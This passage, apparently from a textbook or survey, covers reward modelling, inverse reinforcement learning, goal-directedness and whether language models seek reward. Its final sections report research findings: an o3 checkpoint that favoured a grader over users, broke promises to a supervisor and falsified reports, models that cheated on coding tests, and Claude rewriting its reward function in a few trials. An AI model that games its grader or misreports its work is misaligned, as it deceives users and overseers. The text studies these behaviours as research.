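Developers choose r to minimize the log loss of these predictions, so fitting the reward is supervised learning. If people prefer one response to another two-thirds of the time, the fitted rewards differ by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the preference rate is 90 percent, they differ by about 2.2.

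The model assumes completeness, since every pair of responses gets a gap, even if the annotators found them incomparable. It also goes beyond transitivity by requiring the gap between A and C to equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so two of the frequencies determine the third. Because the gaps are finite, a large enough advantage elsewhere can outweigh any fault, which rules out strict priorities and so builds in continuity. Independence is assumed only later, when reinforcement learning averages the rewards. The comparisons cannot test independence because they are between single responses, not gambles.

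The units of the learned reward are therefore doubtful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the strength of a preference by the risks a person would take, while the Bradley–Terry model measures it by how consistently people choose. Suppose 99 percent of annotators prefer a response without a typing error, but only 60 percent prefer one without a subtle medical error. The fitted reward gaps are 4.6 and 0.4, so the typing error lowers the reward about eleven times as much as the medical error. The formula is also partly a convention because, as Pitis notes, any increasing function of the difference in values is consistent with IIA when there are only two options.

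When annotators compare parts of an agent's behaviour, their answers may also depend on what they expect the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects perfect driving may prefer the cliff road, and an imperfect driver trained on that preference can go over the edge. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A reward fitted to such preferences therefore reflects both what people want and what they expect the agent to do.

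### Cycles and disagreement

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator's ranking is transitive, but the pooled preferences form a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. To match these preferences, a Bradley-Terry reward model would need r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) to each equal ln 2, which is impossible because the three differences always sum to 0. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts every comparison at 50 percent.

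Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these pooled frequencies to study how the result depends on what the reward model can distinguish. A typical reward model turns each response into a list of features and computes a score from them. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's loss exceeds the minimum possible with knowledge of the true frequencies by the sum of two terms. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same, and the *agreement cost* arises when no single score can reproduce the preferences that remain after those responses are merged.

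In the example, A has only the first of two features, B has only the second, and C has both. If the reward model detects only the first feature, it can't distinguish A from C. Preferences between these two and B are even on average, so the cycle doesn't appear and the agreement cost is 0, but the embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison. If the model detects both features, the embedding loss is 0 and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the error has a different source but is no smaller.

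Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data and in real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. However, a score does not have to use an added feature, so adding one never worsens the best possible fit to the same comparisons. Any increase in the total must therefore come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the reward. The more robust conclusion is that better features cannot remove the error due to cycles.

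Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same limitation. It inverts the formula for π\* and replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with λ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]. Dong and colleagues extend their result to DPO.

Disagreement among annotators can make the fitted reward misleading even when their combined preferences don't form a cycle. If 60 percent of annotators slightly prefer A to B and 40 percent find A offensive, the fitted reward favours A. Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities could favour B, but it requires the strength of each person's preference on a common scale, which pooled votes don't provide. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 result that the fitted reward ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others.

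### What current recipes use

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents the standard method as fitting a Bradley–Terry reward and then maximizing it with a KL penalty. In practice, the penalty is now optional. *Olmo 3* (2025) removes it "as a common practice" and reports no over-optimization or instability as a result. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to 0 and notes that recent large open systems have converged on omitting it. The five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) use neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus.

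Other recipes keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference, while *ARMOR* tests resetting the reference to the best model so far. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger penalty delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an objective that adds an entropy bonus for each token.

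Without either term, the objective is expected reward again, and the best policy in the earlier example always gives the good answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such an objective, with no reference to the original model, risks catastrophic forgetting of earlier abilities. The original model still influences the result, but only through the training method, which starts from that model and usually limits the size of each update.

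Omitting the penalty is easier to justify when a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding. Learned rewards are still easy to exploit. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an early version of the recipe improved at first and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its reward model.

Learned rewards are changing. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains against an existing open reward model. *IRPM* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as still common for models that output a single score, but notes a shift towards generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional scalar reward models with a generative one that follows written criteria. *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a generative model to compare each response with a fixed "anchor" response. This worked better than scoring each response separately, which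 used only about a quarter of the available range.

Cycles are still a problem with pairwise verdicts. Comparing every response to the same anchor gives a consistent ranking, but the ranking depends on the anchor. With A as the anchor in the earlier example, C has the highest expected reward because it beats A, although most annotators prefer B to C. With B as the anchor, A has the highest expected reward because it beats B. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) instead compares all pairs of responses that the model generates for a prompt, so a response's reward depends on what else the model tends to produce. If the judge's preferences were cyclic, a model that mostly produced A would get more reward by switching to C, then to B, then back to A, and training might never settle.

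The last stage of *DeepSeek-V4*'s training has no reward. The developers first use reinforcement learning to train teachers that specialize in areas such as mathematics and coding. They then train a single student to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten of these teachers. If the teachers were exactly optimal for penalized objectives with the same reference and the same λ, and the weights added to 1, the best student would be optimal for the weighted average of their rewards. Real teachers are not exactly optimal, so the student's objective is to match their probabilities, regardless of the rewards used to train them.

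## Judging whether a trained agent maximizes expected utility

Suppose Alice has worked out her rewards for gardening, and engineers have used them to train a neural network that now controls Bob, her robot. Bob mows neatly. A neighbour who remarks that Bob maximizes expected utility could mean any of four things:

- *Alice's preferences fit a reward.* Some Markov reward ranks policies as she does.
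- *Training scored Bob by expected return.* The algorithm adjusted the network to raise that number.
- *Bob's policy is close to the best one.* Little return remains to be gained.
- *Bob pursues a utility of his own.* Something in the network represents how good outcomes are, and Bob acts to bring about the better ones.

The representation theorems support only the claim about Alice. Bowling and colleagues derive a reward from someone's preferences, and their proof involves no learning algorithm or network. The evidence for the claim about Alice is her answers to questions about gambles. The training code shows how Bob was scored during training, and a penalty term there may have made the objective something other than expected return.

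Showing that a policy is close to optimal requires an upper bound on the optimal policy's value. In a small environment, one round of value iteration, starting from the policy's own values, provides this bound. If the Bellman update raises no value by more than ε, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most ε/(1 − γ). This is because the update reduces the largest shortfall d to at most γd while raising each value by at most ε, so d can be no larger than ε + γd.

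If the machine operator never repairs anything, a good machine is worth 56.2 and a worn one 40. One update raises the worn machine's value to −5 + 0.9 × 56.2 = 45.6, a gain of 5.6, so the operator loses at most 5.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 56 compared with the best policy. The true loss is 16.3, so the bound is loose, but computing it does not require knowing the best policy. Nobody can run this check on every state of a real garden, though, and a high test score shows only that the best policy scores at least as high.

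Good performance also does not establish that an agent is pursuing a goal. A chess endgame table plays perfectly by looking up the right move for each position. Poor performance does not rule out a goal either, since a weak club player can try hard to win and still lose.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

A robot with a jammed wheel drives in circles. We can describe it as maximizing a reward if we choose the reward after seeing what it does. A reward for doing whatever a given policy prescribes makes that policy optimal if it is deterministic and has no memory, as with driving in circles. A reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, including those that toss coins.

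Any behaviour is therefore consistent with the claim that an agent maximizes some reward. The claim also cannot be used to predict behaviour, because the observer has to know what the policy does in a state before writing the reward for that state.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), is the problem of finding a reward that observed behaviour maximizes in a given environment. The behaviour is optimal if, in every state, the chosen action is worth at least as much as each alternative. These conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards, and normally a whole region of rewards satisfies them, always including a reward of 0 for everything.

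Suppose an observer knows all of an operator's rewards except the repair cost c, and sees the operator repair worn machines at once and leave good ones running. This behaviour is optimal for any c between −10 and about 10.6, where a negative cost would mean that the operator enjoys repairs. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards under which each observed action beats its best alternative by a wide margin. Here the margins in the two states add up to about 11 + 0.5c, so the rule gives the highest cost that fits the behaviour, about 10.6. The true cost is 5, but the behaviour is optimal at both costs, so the estimate of 10.6 depends on the choice of rule.

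The observer has also assumed that the operator is competent. Someone who wanted to lose money, but always chose the worst way to do it, would behave exactly the same way. Pitis cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's 2018 "No Free Lunch" theorem for inverse reinforcement learning, and argues that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, past behaviour would reveal little about future behaviour.

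Potential-based reward shaping adds to the ambiguity because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. An observer therefore cannot tell from optimal behaviour alone which potential function, if any, the designer used.

### Predictions that could fail

In the Left–Right example with γ = 0.9, an agent crosses to Right at once and stays there whether it receives the original reward (−1 for crossing, +1 for each later step in Right) or the second one (8 for crossing, 0 for everything else).

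If a way back from Right to Left is now opened, with a reward of 0 for using it, the agent should still stay in Right under the original reward. Under the second, it should cross, go back and cross again, collecting 8 every other step for a total of about 42. (Proper shaping would give a reward of −10 for going back, but an observer who had never seen a way back would not know to include it.) The two guesses about the agent's goal fit everything observed so far equally well, but they predict different behavior once the way back is open.

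Attributing a goal to an agent is informative when it helps predict what the agent will do in new situations. Simplicity matters for the same reason. The trivial reward for a policy needs an entry for every state, so it is as long as the policy and gives no information about states nobody has seen. "Reach the coin" is short and applies to every level of a game. Simplicity alone is not enough, because "reach the coin, competently" and "avoid the coin, always choosing the worst action" describe the same behavior and are about equally short.

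*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility, with some randomness, than by assuming that it chooses at random. The score can also cover a set of candidate utilities. If that set includes the trivial rewards, the robot with the jammed wheel also gets a high score, so the result depends heavily on which candidates the researcher includes.

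Psychologists have an older test, called outcome devaluation, which Abel and Ho describe. A rat learns to find water in a maze. At this stage a rat with a goal and a rat with a habit behave the same way, so the experimenter moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, with minimal further training, psychologists take this as evidence that it had a goal. If it keeps going there, they attribute its behavior to habit.

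*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports the best-known result of this kind in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game that gives a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. They still jumped gaps and dodged monsters skilfully, so their abilities had carried over to the new levels, but they seemed to have learned a goal other than reaching the coin. The reward was correct throughout. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

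That remedy works when the designer can think of situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the remedy may fail for a model whose goal is to satisfy whatever process scores it. Such a model does well on every training example, however varied, if it correctly guesses what the scorer rewards.

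### Reward as a training signal

The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout (2022), argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward will probably not be a trained agent's main goal, though the agent may care about it to a lesser degree. The argument starts from what the number does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, an agent takes action a in state s and later receives the return G. Training then changes the network's settings θ by

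αG ∇ ln π(a | s),

where α is a small step size and the gradient ∇ ln π(a | s) points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The return only scales the change. The network itself takes in s and gives out action probabilities, and need never receive G.

TurnTrout imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever in the robot's network led it to put the trash in, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its network. It has no obvious motive to seize the button, because its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to pursue button presses. If it cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

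TurnTrout argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly pursue it. Selection for reward is also selection for everything that goes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours agents that seek red objects just as strongly. CoinRun fits this argument well, with the right-hand end of the level in place of the red object.

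Another objection is that methods such as value iteration provably converge to the optimal policy. These guarantees depend on taking every state and action into account, however remote. TurnTrout points out that, by the same logic, a person whose brain learned this way would travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real agents never try most of the actions available to them, so they never learn how rewarding those actions would be.

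The replies to the essay mostly concern how far it applies. In the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, one contributor compares two networks trained by REINFORCE to choose between two levers, where only the left lever initially gives a reward. The first network receives no input and learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely. The second is a recurrent network, which has a memory. It sees its past rewards, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time during training. With its weights frozen, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a change and then switches. REINFORCE has therefore trained a habit into the first network, while the second passes the devaluation test with reward as the outcome.

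This refutes any claim that the algorithm alone determines what a trained agent pursues. It is weaker evidence that such agents prefer reward to the task, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task. Another contributor points to programs that search for reward while running. AlphaZero, which plays board games, looks ahead for moves with the highest expected result, and a language-model system can generate several responses and return the one that a reward model scores highest. In 2023, TurnTrout limited the essay's scope to policy-gradient methods without an explicit model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

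In a later essay, TurnTrout withdraws the argument that agents could not come to value reward early in training because they would not yet know what reward was. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. TurnTrout now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022 but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. The prediction fails if a published result shows a system that, more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, chooses reward without completing the task, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself. Hard-coding the answers to a test does not count, because the model is exploiting a badly specified task.

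As evidence, TurnTrout cites an Anthropic study that tried to gradually lead Claude to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But an agent can seek reward without rewriting its reward function, and TurnTrout acknowledges a lack of experimental data on those cases.

Contrary to another of the essay's claims, rewards can express how good outcomes are. Alice's rewards express her preferences if they reproduce her ranking, and the same numbers can then scale the updates to Bob's network. But she cannot infer that Bob ends up with her ranking. Shaping, which TurnTrout mentions as a counterexample to the view that rewards encode ultimate preferences, shows that two reward functions can express the same preferences and still have very different effects on learning.

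### Optimistic agents

An agent can also pursue a goal effectively but still fail a test for expected-utility maximization. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter studied agents that can consider only a limited number of hypotheses and plan over a much shorter period than their designer cares about. They proposed axioms of rational choice that allow such agents to be optimistic, meaning that they act on the most favourable hypothesis the evidence has not ruled out.

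Suppose a safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 every round. An uncertain lever gives either 1 every round or nothing ever, and the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it gives 1. The designer wants a high total over 1,000 rounds, but the agent can plan only ten rounds ahead. Trying the uncertain lever once lowers the expected reward for that round by 0.5, while the expected gain over the other nine rounds is 9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.36. An agent that maximizes expected utility over ten rounds therefore never tries the uncertain lever, and it collects 600 in total. An optimistic agent tries the uncertain lever first and switches to the safe one if it gets nothing. Its expected total is about 639.

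An agent that could plan for all 1,000 rounds would try the lever too, so optimism here compensates for short foresight. It can also compensate for bad beliefs. If the agent believed the uncertain lever had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the reward, it wouldn't try the lever even with long-range planning, and would lose about 400 if the lever did in fact give the reward. But optimism is dangerous when an experiment can't be undone. For example, an optimistic robot may drive off a ledge because nothing it has seen rules out a soft landing.

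The optimist's choices look inconsistent to an observer. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the untried lever works and another pays 1 if it does not. The optimist judges each ticket by its most favourable hypothesis, so it values each at 1, although the two together can never pay more than 1. No single probability that the lever works fits both valuations. Researchers who used such bets to test for a utility function would conclude that the agent had none, even though it was collecting more reward than the agent that passed the test.

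### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can ask a language model directly which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put each pair in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

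Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

The larger the language model, the better such utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. But a vNM utility requires much more than a ranking without cycles, which a model could also produce by ordering outcomes alphabetically.

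The tests with lotteries are more informative. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable, even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when one outcome was that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election and the others named individual candidates. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Linear functions of the models' internal activations could also predict the fitted utilities, more accurately in larger models. This is evidence that the networks contain information about the utilities, but not that they use it to decide.

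When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $1,000 now and other sums after 1 to 60 months, it discounted the later sums hyperbolically. Hyperbolic curves fitted the choices of larger models better. Hyperbolic discounting violates Koopmans' stationarity, so a return with one fixed γ would not represent these preferences.

The design limits what these results can establish. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report that two outcomes are incomparable, so the study measured decisiveness instead of testing completeness directly. A model that always answered "A" would also appear indifferent, because averaging over the two orders in which each pair is presented gives 50 percent for every pair.

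Later work questions whether a single utility function is the right description of a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings within one model predict its choices better than a single ranking does. Suppose a model uses the ranking ABC in 60 percent of its answers and CBA in the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60 percent of the time. These choices resemble those from one slightly noisy ranking, but a single Thurstonian ranking with equal variances, fitted to A over B and B over C, predicts that the model prefers A to C 69 percent of the time.

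Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked for numbers instead of choices. Six models estimated, for example, how much a person would pay for a given flight, apartment or hotel, and their answers departed widely from any single utility function. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they do not directly contradict the earlier study. Both results can also be right, because a model can rank options consistently even if its estimates of the differences between them are inconsistent. Its answers might put A $50 above B, B $30 above C, and A only $40 above C. The ranking is consistent, but the first two differences imply that A should be $80 above C, and an agent needs consistent amounts to trade off quantities.

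*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a stricter test. It starts with an outcome and weakens or strengthens the property that makes it worth choosing, in steps, to form a ladder of seven versions. A judge model screened 146 such ladders, comparing every pair of versions in both orders to check that each step was an improvement. A coherent utility should rise at every step, which is harder to achieve by chance than a good overall fit to unrelated outcomes.

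### Whether the fitted utilities guide behaviour

People usually work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same effect in seven language models. They first repeated the choice experiment with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies, and again found coherent choices. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices not used for fitting.

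They then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two texts without seeing the promises. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

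The models could have written better. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, their text won 77 percent of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", its text won 61 percent. When winning would have funded something plainly harmful, the text won only about 40 percent of comparisons against text written with no stated consequence.

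Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence of motivation in other settings. Their evidence is good for effort on writing tasks, because the controls rule out the possibilities that the judges were insensitive or that the models were already writing as well as they could. The implications for behaviour in general are less clear, because the models may not have believed in the sponsor, or training may have taught them to serve the user equally well whatever the stakes, which most developers would welcome. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

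In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues studied how fully models pursue goals set by a user. They estimated each model's capability from its performance on subtasks, then measured how much of that capability it used on the full task. Most models did not use all of it, and motivational prompts helped only moderately. The score on the full task alone therefore cannot show how much of a failure is due to limited ability and how much to incomplete pursuit of the goal.

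### Tests for reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models pursue the approval of a grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. They changed a model's beliefs about what the grader likes by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. They could not simply tell the model, because it might not take the statement at face value. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

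The method uses two copies of a model. One copy is given documents saying that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and that users prefer explicit loops. The other is given documents saying the reverse. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, then beliefs about the grader have more influence than beliefs about users. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict because, in early trials with documents about a single authority, models inferred that others must want the same thing, and the measurement could not identify whose preferences the models were following.

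To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's average tendency to favor the grader over users, leadership and the law increased during the run. Results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, whereas a general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described would have affected all pairs.

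In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing about whether honesty or finishing the task matters more:

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
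|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A similar difference appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

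Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more responsive to the grader. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The effect of reward-based training therefore varies a lot between models. The o3 trend also comes from a single run.

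Højmark and colleagues also describe an experiment on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of graders, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This goes further than finding a utility in a network's activations, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does.

These results weaken the expectation that reward will play only a small part in what trained models pursue. They do not settle TurnTrout's prediction, which requires a model that gives up the task for reward and interferes with the reward signal. In the promise test, breaking the promise also completes the task, so a model that does so has not given up the task for reward. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to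 its network. It needed much adjustment before it worked, so a negative result for a new model could mean that the model does not seek reward or that the documents did not have their intended effect.

### A checklist, applied to the late o3 checkpoint

1. *Do the designer's preferences fit a reward?* The experiments do not bear on this. Answering it would require asking the developers about gambles, including how much unfinished work they would accept to avoid a broken promise.
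2. *Did training score the agent by expected return?* Broadly, yes. The run was reinforcement learning on graders' scores, though any penalty terms would change the exact objective.
3. *Is the policy close to the best one?* Unknown. No one can compute the best possible score on open-ended coding tasks, and a rising score does not bound what remains.
4. *Does a simple goal predict its behaviour in new situations?* To some extent. "Do what the grader rewards" predicts the direction of the change in coding style, broken promises and falsified reports, but less reliably in some sets of coding tasks than in others.
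5. *Does its behaviour change when the outcome loses its value?* Yes. When breaking a promise no longer seemed likely to earn the grader's approval, the checkpoint mostly stopped doing it.
6. *Do its choices fit a single utility?* The tests included no gambles, so they cannot show whether it weighs approval by its probability or how much approval it would give up for anything else.
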